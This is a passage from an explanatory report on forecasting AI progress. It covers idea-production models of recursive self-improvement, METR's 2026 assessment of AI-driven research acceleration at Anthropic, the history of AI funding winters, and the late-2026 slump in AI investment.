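| A breakthrough alone | 4.2 years | 28% | 19% |
| Both | 4.2 years | 0% | 19% |

The median hardly changes with these numbers, but the range of plausible dates does. A required breakthrough can delay the milestone by many years, even if the trend continues unchanged. It brings the milestone forward only if it can replace some of the progress the forecaster expected from the trend. Patel can therefore be cautious about the next few years and still expect rapid change later.

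The table overstates the chance of an early date because it assumes that a breakthrough takes effect at once. The Transformer's full advantage took years of growth in compute to appear. If the effect took two years to arrive, the 28% chance of reaching the milestone within two years would fall to zero.

The six-year average is also little more than a guess, because it comes from three events chosen in hindsight. The next major breakthrough may not be the one required to reach the milestone. If only half of breakthroughs are relevant, the average wait becomes 12 years and the chance of waiting more than a decade rises from 19% to 43%.

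## Is AI already speeding up its own development?

Until recently, people did all the research that produces new methods. AI systems now write code and run experiments at the companies that develop them. Research uplift is the factor by which these systems multiply researchers' output. If AI helps researchers build better AI, which then helps them more, the result is a loop that researchers call recursive self-improvement. This loop could change the rate of progress that an extrapolation holds constant. Whether it does depends on how fast the uplift grows and how fast research gets harder.

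### When does the loop feed itself?

Whitfill and colleagues' equation for algorithmic progress is an example of what economists call an idea-production equation. Their main version counts only experimental compute as research effort, but effort can also include the work of people and of AI systems. With R for total effort, the equation becomes

growth of A = θ × R^λ / A^β

The level of software, A, is again the algorithmic multiplier on training compute, and the constant θ sets the units. λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work, and β measures how much harder each gain becomes as software improves. The ratio r = λ/β is the number of times software doubles each time effort doubles.

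If AI does all the research, and software that is twice as good lets the same chips do twice as much of it, R is proportional to A and the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). When r is above 1, each doubling comes sooner than the last. For example, with β = 1 and r = 1.3, each doubling takes 19% less time than the one before. When r is below 1, progress slows down even though AI does all the research. With β = 1 and r = 0.7, each doubling takes 23% more time than the one before.

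Most research still involves people, and a tool can help them without starting such a loop. Suppose a coding tool doubles every researcher's effort and then never gets any better, λ and β are both 1, and software had been improving threefold a year. The rate of software progress doubles at first, but researchers then use up the easy ideas faster, so growth falls to 1.2 times the old rate after one year and 1.06 times after two. Software ends up one doubling ahead of its old path and keeps that lead of about seven and a half months. On a logarithmic chart, the line steepens for a while and then returns to its old slope at a higher level.

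For a lasting change, the uplift has to keep growing. Let each doubling of software add φ doublings of research effort through better AI help, while hiring and new chips raise effort at a rate g regardless. Total effort then grows at g + φ × (growth of A), and the growth rate settles at

growth of A = r × g / (1 − r × φ)

| r × φ | Software growth compared with no AI help |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1× |
| 0.25 | 1.3× |
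| 0.5 | 2× |
| 0.75 | 4× |
| 1 or more | No stable rate; growth keeps accelerating |

If the strength of the feedback loop is below 1, the loop amplifies the growth in people and chips but can't replace it. Software progress would still slow if hiring and chip purchases stopped growing. The loop makes the trend line steeper, but a forecaster can extrapolate it once its slope is known. At 1 or more, the line bends upwards and progress no longer has a constant doubling time.

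φ is unlikely to stay the same, because it should rise as AI takes over more kinds of research work. A company could therefore spend a year on a steeper but straight line and then cross the threshold, with nothing in its earlier scores to give the date.

### Scarce compute for experiments

AI can supply research labour much faster than anyone can build chips. Somebody still has to test the ideas, and the tests need compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which the rate of software progress is proportional to

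L^0.55 × E^0.45

L is research labour, whether human or AI, and E is compute for experiments. Ten times as much labour with the same compute makes software progress 3.5 times as fast.

This raises the threshold. If AI supplies all the labour and compute stays fixed, each doubling of software adds only 0.55 doublings of effort, so the loop sustains itself only if r is above 1.8. Whitfill and colleagues put λ/β at 0.95, but they treat compute as the only input, so their estimate doesn't apply directly here. Even so, a similar value would leave the loop well short of the threshold unless the supply of chips also grew.

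The formula may still overstate the strength of the loop. It assumes that labour can replace compute without limit, so enough researchers could make progress at any speed on a single chip. If testing each idea takes some minimum amount of compute, then compute limits the speed of progress no matter how much labour is added. Gundlach and colleagues found that some inventions help only at scale, which suggests that the minimum is sometimes large. But better software also reduces the compute that some experiments need, and better researchers waste fewer experiments, so a fixed stock of chips may support more progress than the formula implies.

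### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Most of the numbers needed to apply these equations are company secrets. Outsiders have come closest to them in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which METR published on 5 November after working with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October.

Mowshowitz quotes METR's list of what it could examine. It included benchmark scores for unreleased models, the history of algorithmic efficiency in pretraining and reinforcement learning, training compute, headcount, staff surveys, the amount of code written, and spending on AI agents. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff, though these left out particularly sensitive topics. Three of the unreleased models had finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own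 development?*

In METR's main published measurement, which uses Anthropic's own version of the ECI (the AECI), growth since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before. METR judges overall that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of that baseline period falls after the general speed-up of 2024, so METR isn't just measuring the arrival of reasoning models again.

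Accounts of the report give several ranges for the speed-up, and they describe different things.

| Range | What it describes |
|---|---|
| 1.5 to 2.8 times | Statistical uncertainty in the AECI estimate (95% confidence interval) |
| 1.3 to 3 times | True values that would not surprise METR, given all its evidence |
| 1.1 to 2.9 times | Results of analysing the benchmarks in different ways |

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives the last range. The middle range is METR's own for its headline conclusion, and it is the best one to use in a forecast because it allows for more than statistical noise.

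METR's report of about 100 pages is heavily redacted because the agreement let Anthropic remove anything that wasn't already public. METR was free to disclose that material had been removed and to publish its highest-level conclusions. It concedes that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal, and that even its own team disagreed about how to interpret the evidence.

### Is "twice as fast" right?

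Toby Ord gives the strongest reason to doubt that AI is already speeding up its own development, as Rodriguez reports on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Like Todd, he thinks the much larger training run behind Claude Mythos Preview may have caused a one-off jump in ability. If the fitted line allows for a jump, progress since October 2025 is only about 1.4 times as fast as before.

On both readings, Anthropic gained about as much in the past year as in the previous two, but the readings imply different forecasts for the next year. If part of the gain was a jump that won't recur, a forecaster should extend the slope of 1.4, not 1.9. METR's data on compute counts against the simplest version of Ord's argument, because METR is confident that training compute did not start growing faster. But compute can grow at a steady average rate and still increase in uneven steps, and a large step just after the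 break in the trend line would make the new slope look steeper than it is.

The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that METR based its conclusion mainly on evidence that Anthropic redacted, and that the test scores were only the part left unredacted. METR says the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. That statement deserves some weight because METR has a record of publishing results that weaken its own claims, but outsiders can't check the evidence.

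Lorica reports that the speed-up also falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. To explain the difference, METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up with its rivals, or may have tuned its earlier models less closely to the benchmarks. Either would mean that its growth before October 2025 was unusually slow, which would exaggerate the change.

Anthropic's earlier estimates were slightly lower than METR's. Mowshowitz notes that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety document Anthropic published with the model in September, put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. A system card for a Haiku model, from Anthropic's line of smaller models, gave about 1.7, and adding the newest internal models raised the estimate to 1.9. These figures are consistent, but their agreement adds little evidence because they come from overlapping data on one company's index. Tadepalli,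 an economist, provided a better check by testing METR's result against public data. He expected to cast doubt on the result but was convinced by it.

The AECI also covers only work that a program or a language model can grade. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report METR's warning that "messy" tasks may not have sped up as much. Naam's comparison with real research tasks at OpenAI and Google suggests the same. But there is some evidence that an index of test scores can miss acceleration as well as exaggerate it. Rodriguez points out that AI's progress on mathematics benchmarks hasn't sped up much, even though AI systems have begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

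### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's share has grown since. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the figure.

The remaining evidence is mostly circumstantial. The acceleration began around October 2025, when Claude became able to write code by itself for hours at a time. A burst of hiring, a new source of data or a research breakthrough could have started it, but Rodriguez reports that METR doesn't think these can explain why it has lasted. Staff say they now test ideas they would once have had to drop. They also told METR that AI mostly assists people and rarely contributes anything of its own, although there are signs this will change soon.

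If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, it makes Anthropic's progress about 60% faster than it would otherwise be, a smaller effect than 80% may sound. With the old rate of progress set at 1 and the new rate at 1.9, AI accounts for 0.72 of the extra 0.9. Without AI, Anthropic would still be progressing at about 1.2 times the old rate.

Tadepalli thinks even that is too high. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but companies also use compute for experiments. A company whose researchers become several times as productive has a strong incentive to buy them more compute, because otherwise much of their extra work will go untested. When he counts this compute separately, he attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI. This roughly follows from the exponents in Greenblatt's model. If labour and experimental compute grow by the same factor, labour is responsible for 55%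 of the gain, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%. AI would then be speeding up progress by only about 26%.

The argument relies on Anthropic's incentives, not on a published figure for its experimental compute, but it is plausible given how fast the company's total spending on compute has grown. One could still credit AI with the whole gain, because nobody would have bought the extra compute without AI researchers to use it. That is partly a dispute about words, but the distinction matters to a forecast because AI labour can grow as fast as software improves, while the gain from chips lasts only as long as the company can keep buying more of them.

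### How much faster are the researchers?

A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger uplift for researchers, and Cotra (2026) calculates its size in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the redacted evidence.

Capability depends on training compute as well as algorithms, so if compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast for the overall rate of progress to double. By her calculation, they have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast. The growth rates given earlier produce a similar answer. With compute growing fivefold a year, algorithms must improve 2.7 times as fast if their old rate was 10× a year, and 3.5 times as fast if it was 3×.

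Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 times because the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain. She then assumes that labour and experimental compute matter equally. If compute for experiments doesn't grow faster, the uplift to labour must be the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or 4 to 9 times. Since faster progress uses up easy ideas sooner, the uplift has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. She estimates that after several months of this growth, the uplift is now about 10 times.

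She means it is as if researchers had ten days to work for every day that passes. This differs from turning each researcher into a team of ten, because ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one.

Anthropic's staff give a similar number. According to The Indian Express, those who use its most capable internal model say they are about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what staff reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months before. Both figures are weak, although they look like independent confirmation of each other. Cotra's depends heavily on the assumption that experimental compute did not speed up. In Greenblatt's model, tripling software progress takes a 7.4-fold uplift if the gain comes from labour alone, but only a threefold one if compute rises in proportion. If Tadepalli is right about compute, the staff's figure is far too high and does not confirm Cotra's.

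The 12 comes from informal Slack polls and interviews, and METR itself had warned against such evidence. In May 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that its conclusion about automated research lacked adequate support. METR thought the company's staff survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* raised similar doubts about a later survey, asking what question the staff had answered, how long they had spent on it, and whether Anthropic's leaders believed the result.

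The rise from about 6 to 12 may be more informative than either number. If staff overstated their productivity by the same factor both times, the uplift still doubled in a few months. But staff may exaggerate more when a model is more impressive.

METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) estimates the speedup from Anthropic's report that contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did in 2021–2024. Research involves more than coding, so research output rose by less than that. Under standard economic assumptions, Kwa calculates that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's output. In one simple model, where coding has a weight of one third in research output, eight times as much code gives 8^(1/3), or exactly twice, the output.

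Kwa assumes that a line of code is worth as much now as before 2025. If AI writes longer code for the same job, or researchers merge code they would not have bothered to write before, the true uplift is smaller than he estimates. He notes that others at METR disagree with him. Still, his estimate does not depend on people's impressions of their own productivity.

### Has the loop started to feed itself?

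Two months before METR's report, Cunningham and colleagues (September 2026) found that the feedback from AI to AI research was not yet self-sustaining. METR's result is compatible with this finding, because feedback that isn't self-sustaining can still speed up progress. If AI caused the whole doubling and growth had settled at its new rate, software would be improving 2.7 to 3.5 times as fast as it would without AI, which corresponds to an r × φ between about 0.63 and 0.71. If AI caused only part of the acceleration, r × φ is lower.

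This calculation is rough, since growth has had only a year to settle and φ has probably been rising. But it shows that a company could double its pace while its progress still depended on hiring and new chips. Such a company might also be close to the threshold, since going from 0.7 to 1 would take an increase of less than 50% in either r or φ.

Cotra thinks the effect could compound very quickly, and that naively extrapolating this compounding implies superintelligence within a year. METR is more cautious but sees a significant risk of further acceleration. It found no sign that algorithms, data, or compute for training or experiments would hold Anthropic back over the next 12 months. It isn't confident in this finding, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more. Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks in METR's report, the part most relevant to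 whether the acceleration can sustain itself.

Another argument for compounding is the growth in the share of research that Claude does from end to end. According to Rodriguez, this share was close to zero early in 2026 and about a quarter by August, with people still supervising. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and plausibly approaches full automation by the end of that year. The extrapolation relies on only a few months of data, and the tasks that AI takes over first are probably the easiest. Tasks that remain with people can also slow down the rest of the work, so automating the last quarter could matter more than automating the first.

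The report still changed some experts' forecasts. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. He now says he was seriously wrong and that the report makes him think superintelligence within one to two years is much more likely. Shlegeris gives about a one in three chance that companies build it within the next year. These informed opinions show how much the result surprised people who had studied the question. But they are reactions to the same report, so they aren't separate evidence that the loop is compounding.

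### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its set of rules for handling dangerous capabilities, has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". As Cotra summarises it, the threshold is met when overall capabilities are improving, or are about to improve, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause.

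In August 2026 Anthropic reported that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. Using the company's private numbers, METR estimated a factor of 1.97, with an interval too wide to distinguish that from 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

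Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, responded on the day of METR's report. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that many of METR's conclusions match his own, and that AI is speeding up research by an amount that is hard to state exactly. He defended the redactions, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. He also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stands relative to its policy.

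Anthropic's filings for its stock market listing have answered part of that. Around the time of METR's report, the company said in a filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Rodriguez reports that in a later filing it says it has crossed the threshold, based on both its current pace and what it expects from its next models. This supports METR's estimate of the speed, but doesn't show how much of the speed comes from AI labour and how much from compute for experiments. The promised analysis would need to show that for an outsider to calculate anything about the loop.

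### From one company to the field

Most AI timelines concern the best system anyone has built, so a forecaster needs to know whether Anthropic's acceleration applies to the whole field. There is little public evidence so far that it does, since the best public ECI scores are still close to the trend line they have followed since the first reasoning models.

This may be partly because Anthropic was catching up. Once it reaches the frontier, either its growth will slow to its rivals' rate or the best score will start to rise faster. Delay could also hide an acceleration, since the newest models in METR's data were still unreleased when METR wrote its report.

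Other developers have similar tools, and nothing in the idea-production equation is specific to Anthropic. But uplift also depends on how much compute a company has for experiments and how it organises its research, so one company's factor of two can't simply be applied to the rest.

It should be possible to settle this fairly soon from the public scores. If the whole field doubled its pace from the current 14 ECI points a year, the best score after six months would be 7 points above the old trend, equal to half a year of progress at the old rate. At 1.4 times the old pace, the gap after six months would be less than 3 points, and it would not reach 7 until more than a year after the speedup began.

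## What did earlier collapses of AI funding do to progress?

AI can speed up its own development only while companies keep paying for researchers and chips, and they pay only while they or their investors expect a return. By the usual account, confidence in AI has collapsed twice and funding fell with it, in periods researchers call AI winters. EA Forum's *AI winter* gives the popular dates, 1974–1980 and 1987–1993, but historians dispute whether the first one happened.

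### How promises turn into cuts

A boom tends to start with success on an easy version of a problem, which raises hopes for the full version. Researchers competing for money have a reason to encourage those hopes, since a bold proposal often wins funding over a modest one. When the results fall short of the promises, funders withdraw their support.

Developers can lose their funding even when progress is steady. Suppose a speech recogniser makes half as many errors every four years. If its developers promised that rate, their funders will be content after four years. If they promised a tenfold reduction in that time, the system will make five times as many errors as promised, and they may lose their funding. The trend in errors is the same in both cases, so a chart of past results does not show which developers are at risk of losing their funding.

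Early AI was especially exposed to funding collapses, as the historian Thomas Haigh explains in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (Communications of the ACM). A few well-connected labs did most of the work. They needed large and expensive computers and produced little that anyone could sell, so they had to persuade a few rich sponsors that a spectacular success was close.

The rate of AI progress depends partly on how much progress people expect. Funding pays for compute and staff, which improve AI, and the expectation of further improvement brings in more funding. A trend measured during a long period of confidence therefore reflects the funding that confidence attracted. Investors who believe an extrapolation help to make it come true, but if they lose confidence, the trend can slow even though nobody has reached a technical limit.

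### Machine translation and the ALPAC report

In January 1954, Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a computer translating simple sentences. Over the next decade, US agencies spent about $20 million on machine translation. In 1964, a National Academy of Sciences committee known as ALPAC began reviewing the results for those agencies.

ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) printed recent output from four systems beside the sentences from 1954, and the older sentences were easier to read. The early demonstrations had used simple or selected text, which made them "deceptively encouraging". In one test, people who read raw machine translations of physics papers were 21% slower than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower. Machine translation corrected by people cost the US Air Force a total of $36 per 1,000 Russian words. This was slightly less than its in-house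 translators cost, but more than the $33 that contract translators charged.

ALPAC also doubted that anyone needed machine translation. About 500 translators had registered for work with the US Employment Service in Washington, which had no requests for a full-time translator. So even a better system might have lost its funding.

The committee wanted the government to keep supporting computational linguistics, the study of language with computers, and its chairman suggested $2.5 to $3 million a year. According to a covering letter, he wrote this recommendation because of a fear that the report, read alone, might end support for that research too. The fear was reasonable, since most funded research on language processing at the time was aimed at full-scale translation (Hutchins, 1996).

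A year after the 1966 ALPAC report, Nelson (1967) reported in *Science* that only a few US institutions still had machine-translation projects. But the translation company Pangeanic's website says the ALPAC report's impact has been partly exaggerated, because some projects continued, including one at Wayne State University.

The spending records in ALPAC's appendix show that funding was already unstable, so the report probably hastened a decline more than it started one. The Air Force, the largest funder, cut its spending from $2.0 million in fiscal 1964 to $680,000 in 1965, before the report came out. It may have been waiting for the committee's verdict, but that can't explain a similar cut it made between 1959 and 1962.

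### Was there a winter in the 1970s?

The standard story of the first AI winter centres on James Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician. McCarthy's *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”* says Britain's Science Research Council asked Lighthill to assess AI to help it decide on funding requests. Haigh goes further and says the council wanted to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's lab at Edinburgh, the most important in the country. If Haigh is right, confidence in AI had already fallen before the report, which then lowered it further.

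Lighthill wrote *Artificial Intelligence* as a lay person who had spent two months reading and talking to researchers. He supported practical work on automation and the study of how brains function, but opposed funding ambitious attempts to unite the two in a general science of machine intelligence. The council published his survey with comments from four other academics, including Michie, in the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). Britain then ended support for most university AI research, according to EA Forum. Haigh thinks it remains unclear how, or whether, an attack on one lab led to an international collapse.

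American funding was already changing for other reasons. During the Vietnam War, Congress limited the military to funding research with a direct military use. The National Academies' *Developments in Artificial Intelligence* dates this restriction to the Mansfield Amendment of 1969, while Haigh dates a ban aimed at ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency and the main funder of AI, to 1973. After an American panel raised some of Lighthill's objections, ARPA, renamed DARPA, moved money out of robotics, which hurt the robotics lab at the Stanford Research Institute. But the National Academies report that money for the three leading universities did not "cease or even diminish much". DARPA demanded more reports and more tangible results from them.

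The cut to speech recognition funding was clearer. In 1971 DARPA committed $3 million a year for five years to systems that could understand continuous speech, with a target vocabulary of 1,000 words. Carnegie Mellon University's HARPY system came closest to the goals and may have exceeded them. But nobody had settled the details of testing at the outset, so the result was open to dispute, and some DARPA managers concluded that the programme had failed. DARPA dropped the planned five-year sequel and did not fund speech recognition on a large scale again until 1984. When it resumed funding, it agreed the tests with researchers in advance.

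Haigh's main evidence against a general winter is the membership of SIGART, the AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). It had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by mid-1978. Membership therefore grew about 23% a year during the supposed winter, compared with 19% before it. Membership measures interest, not funding, and Haigh accepts that the elite labs may have suffered. Staff at those labs also wrote most of the memoirs, which could explain why later accounts describe a squeeze on a few labs as a collapse of the whole field.

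### Expert systems and Strategic Computing

The bust of the late 1980s is much less disputed. It followed a boom in expert systems, programs that apply rules drawn from interviews with human specialists. Haigh describes the best-known example, XCON, in *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, also in Communications of the ACM. XCON started with 480 rules and turned customers' orders for Digital Equipment Corporation's computers into configurations the factory could build. The company said XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year.

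Fear of Japanese competition brought public money into AI. Japan had started its Fifth Generation project, a national computing programme that included work on machines people could address in ordinary language. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford professor who founded three companies, warned that the United States would lose its lead in computing unless it invested heavily in expert systems. In 1983 DARPA announced Strategic Computing, a ten-year programme with a planned budget of $1 billion. Its goals included a self-driving land vehicle for the army.

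The National Academies give US federal funding for AI research in these years, in millions of dollars:

| Year | Including Strategic Computing | Excluding it |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 106 | 57 |
| 1985 | 157 | 94 |
| 1986 | 252 | 136 |
| 1987 | 257 | 165 |
| 1988 | 274 | 159 |

Total funding grew by 54% a year from 1984 to 1986 and by only 4% a year over the next two years. So in this record the winter began with slower growth rather than cuts. Slower funding growth alone can slow a trend that needs ever larger inputs, as Moore's law did. DARPA's information sciences budget, which contained its basic AI research, later fell from $35 million in 1991 to $22 million in 1996.

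Some researchers warned of the bust before it came. At a 1984 conference, the Yale professor Drew McDermott described a worst case for the next five years, in which Strategic Computing collapsed, the Fifth Generation went nowhere, every startup failed and researchers renamed their projects to get money. He called this unlikely, but Haigh writes that by the end of the decade it was happening just as described. Federal funding more than doubled in the two years after McDermott's warning, however, so a forecaster who expected an immediate slowdown would have been wrong at first.

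Several things went wrong at about the same time. Companies bought expert systems to reduce their need for experts, then had to hire other experts to maintain the systems' rules. By 1989 Digital Equipment had 59 technical staff doing this. Startups had also sold expensive workstations designed to run Lisp, the main programming language of AI. Ordinary workstations from Sun Microsystems and others improved so quickly that the market for Lisp machines collapsed, an event usually dated to 1987. The collapse ruined AI companies, but AI research benefited from cheaper general-purpose computers.

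DARPA gave up on the self-driving vehicle at the end of 1987. According to Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002), which Haigh quotes, its leaders "elected simply to sweep Strategic Computing under the carpet". They turned to high-performance computing for science. Japan ended the Fifth Generation project in 1992 without the commercial breakthrough its rivals had feared. But the slump wasn't worldwide. In South Korea, AI funding and publications rose steadily through the late 1980s and early 1990s.

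### What slowed down?

Measures of the field moved in different directions after the mid-1980s. The conference figures come from *Between the Booms*, another of Haigh's essays, published in Communications of the ACM.

| What changed | Measure | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Public interest | Mentions of "artificial intelligence" in books | Under a third of the 1980s peak by 2010 |
| Research community | Attendance at AI conferences | Peaked in 1986, lowest around 1999, recovered in the early 2010s |
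| Public funding | US federal spending on AI | Almost stopped growing after 1986 |
| Commercial use | AI-related US patents a year | About 100 in 1985, over 900 in 1996 |
| Technical results | Vocabulary of Dragon's continuous-speech software for personal computers | 5,000 words in 1990, 23,000 in 1997 |

The patent figures overstate progress, because the US patent office also changed its rules on algorithms. But they fit other evidence that companies were building AI techniques into ordinary products, often without calling them AI. For instance, programs that applied encoded rules to business processes came to be called "business logic".

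Speech recognition offers a rough test of what happens when a funder leaves. DARPA was largely absent from the field between 1976 and 1984, but IBM continued its research. In the late 1970s, IBM had a system with a 1,000-word vocabulary that took about an hour to decode a sentence. By 1984, it had one with a 5,000-word vocabulary, though a mainframe had to work overnight on each sentence. Progress continued because another sponsor was willing to pay for it. The gains of the 1990s are weaker evidence of how research fares without funding, because DARPA supported speech research throughout that decade.

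Other technical measures show no obvious halt either. The chess program Belle reached master strength in 1983, Deep Thought beat a grandmaster in 1988, and IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. However, *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, in Communications of the ACM, argues that the methods that mastered chess had little relevance to other tasks. Epoch AI has estimated that training compute doubled roughly every 20 months before 2010, about as fast as chips improved. But the estimate covers few systems, so a temporary dip would be hard to see.

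Research also changed direction. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published an influential paper on backpropagation, a way to train neural networks with several layers. Bell Labs used such networks to read handwritten digits, and by 1996 commercial machines were reading cheques with them. By about 1992 statistical methods had replaced rules written by hand in much language research. Most of this work went under names such as machine learning and pattern recognition. Haigh thinks the loss of faith in the dominant approach made room for these ideas.

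The winter may have delayed a breakthrough in neural networks by years. AI grants became harder to get, which left fewer openings for graduate students and postdocs, and neural networks stayed marginal until the 2010s. Nobody can observe how fast they would have advanced with better funding, and data from the 1990s would not show the delay. More money for the old approach, however, might have achieved little. Cyc, a project to encode everyday knowledge by hand, survived the bust and has grown to 30 million rules without delivering what its founder hoped for.

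### Would a collapse do the same today?

Haigh describes the AI of the last century as mostly academic, funded by governments and rarely used outside the lab. Today's AI is mostly commercial, funded by investors and widely used on the platforms of large technology companies.

With more funders, no single one can end a line of research, as DARPA nearly did with speech recognition. If one company gives up, its rivals can hire its staff. But investors watch each other and can leave together, as they did after the railway and fibre booms, so private money isn't necessarily steadier than public money.

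Large revenue is a better reason to expect the AI industry to last, though the expert-systems industry had paying customers too, and its best-known product reportedly saved tens of millions of dollars a year. Haigh contrasts expert systems with relational databases, which also began as bold ideas in labs but became standard in most companies. Customers could run databases without a team of specialists, while few companies could sustain the staff that expert systems needed. This comparison suggests that forecasters should look at whether customers keep paying once they know the full cost of using AI, as well as at how fast sales are growing.

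Revenue is also better at sustaining spending than at keeping it growing. Even after the bust, the North American market for expert systems was worth roughly $250 million in the late 1990s. An AI company that lost its investors could use its revenue to keep training models, but its budget could grow only as fast as that revenue.

A funding collapse could be more damaging now because growth in compute depends more on AI spending. In the 1990s AI researchers got faster computers every year because businesses and households bought them for other purposes. Today most of the growth in training compute comes from higher spending. If spending merely stopped growing, compute would grow only as fast as chip performance per dollar, which on a logarithmic scale is a quarter of the present rate. In Whitfill and colleagues' compute-only model, a time horizon that now doubles every four months would take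 about 16 months to double. That probably exaggerates the slowdown, but the calculation also assumes that chips keep improving at the same pace after their biggest buyers stop spending more on them.

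## Could money, supply or policy slow progress now?

The Nasdaq Composite, a US stock index dominated by technology companies, reached a record high on 6 October 2026. Investors then began selling AI shares, and the selling sped up in late November. By 25 November, an index of chipmakers had fallen 43% from its June record, and shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, were about 35% below their midyear price (CNA, 2026). AFP calculated that the seven big technology companies that had driven the market lost more than $4 trillion in a month and a half (The Standard, 2026).

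Stocks have since recovered some of their losses. On 1 December the S&P 500 index of large US companies was 5.3% below its record, after falling more than 11%, according to CNA's *Nvidia and other AI stocks recover more of their losses* (2026). The Business Times' *Wall Street ends higher as bruised AI trade steadies* (2026) reported that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, was still about 34% below its October peak. AI shares dropped again on 4 December, after news that OpenAI's sales had stalled.

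Share prices are a poor guide to AI's prospects in this case because several other events could also have lowered them. Democrats did well in the US midterm elections, which made stricter rules for data centers more likely. Nvidia had a leadership crisis, and interest rates were rising. Companies that need to borrow still have to pay the higher rates, whatever caused the increase.

The companies under most pressure are neoclouds, which borrow to buy AI chips and rent them out. CoreWeave, the largest listed one, had revenue of $3.66 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 168% from a year earlier. Its net interest bill was $846 million, or 23% of revenue, based on figures in Asianet Newsable's *CoreWeave Says Demand Is Outstripping Capacity*. Its 2030 bonds yielded about 15% on 10 November, according to CNA's *CoreWeave beats quarterly revenue estimates as AI demand defies growing doubts*,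 and its 2031 bonds yielded almost 18% two weeks later. The company has ruled out new unsecured debt for now (Dina, 2026, *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*) and plans to borrow against particular customer contracts instead.

OpenAI and the data-center developer SB Energy have put off raising money through stock market listings. SB Energy needs $174 billion to meet its contracts and hasn't yet finished a data center. Hindustan Times' *America's $10 trillion AI data centre boom faces delays, rising costs* (2026), which draws on the Financial Times, also cites a count of at least 47 large data-center projects delayed, withdrawn or refused in 2026. Analysts at Bernstein thought only about 35% of the planned US projects were credible. Some customers can also cancel if a developer is late. Anthropic, for instance, can leave a $45 billion agreement with the neocloud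 Nscale if Nscale misses its financing or delivery deadlines.

### Spending plans for 2027

The largest buyers still plan to spend more. At the end of October, Love and Soper (2026) reported in *Big tech's $750 billion AI bet faces strain with slowing core growth* that Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta had kept their plans for about $750 billion of capital expenditure in 2026. The investment bank Jefferies expects the four companies to spend more than $1.04 trillion in 2027 (NDTV Profit, 2026).

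Three other forecasts cover different groups of companies. Key4biz's *Big Tech, la corsa all’AI vale oltre 1.000 miliardi nel 2027* (2026) reports a forecast from the rating agency Moody's, Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports one from the research firm TrendForce, and ITPro's *Data centre and cloud shares slide amid AI gloom* (2026) reports one from the research firm Gartner. Most of the amounts are round lower limits, so the growth rates in the table are approximate.

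| Forecaster | Who spends | 2026 | 2027 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jefferies | Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta | $750 billion | $1.04 trillion | 39% |
| Moody's | The same four, Oracle and CoreWeave | $800 billion | $1 trillion | 25% |
| TrendForce | Nine US and Chinese companies | $957 billion | $1.5 trillion | 60% |
| Gartner | AI providers in general | $1 trillion | $6 trillion over 2027–2030 | 17% a year |

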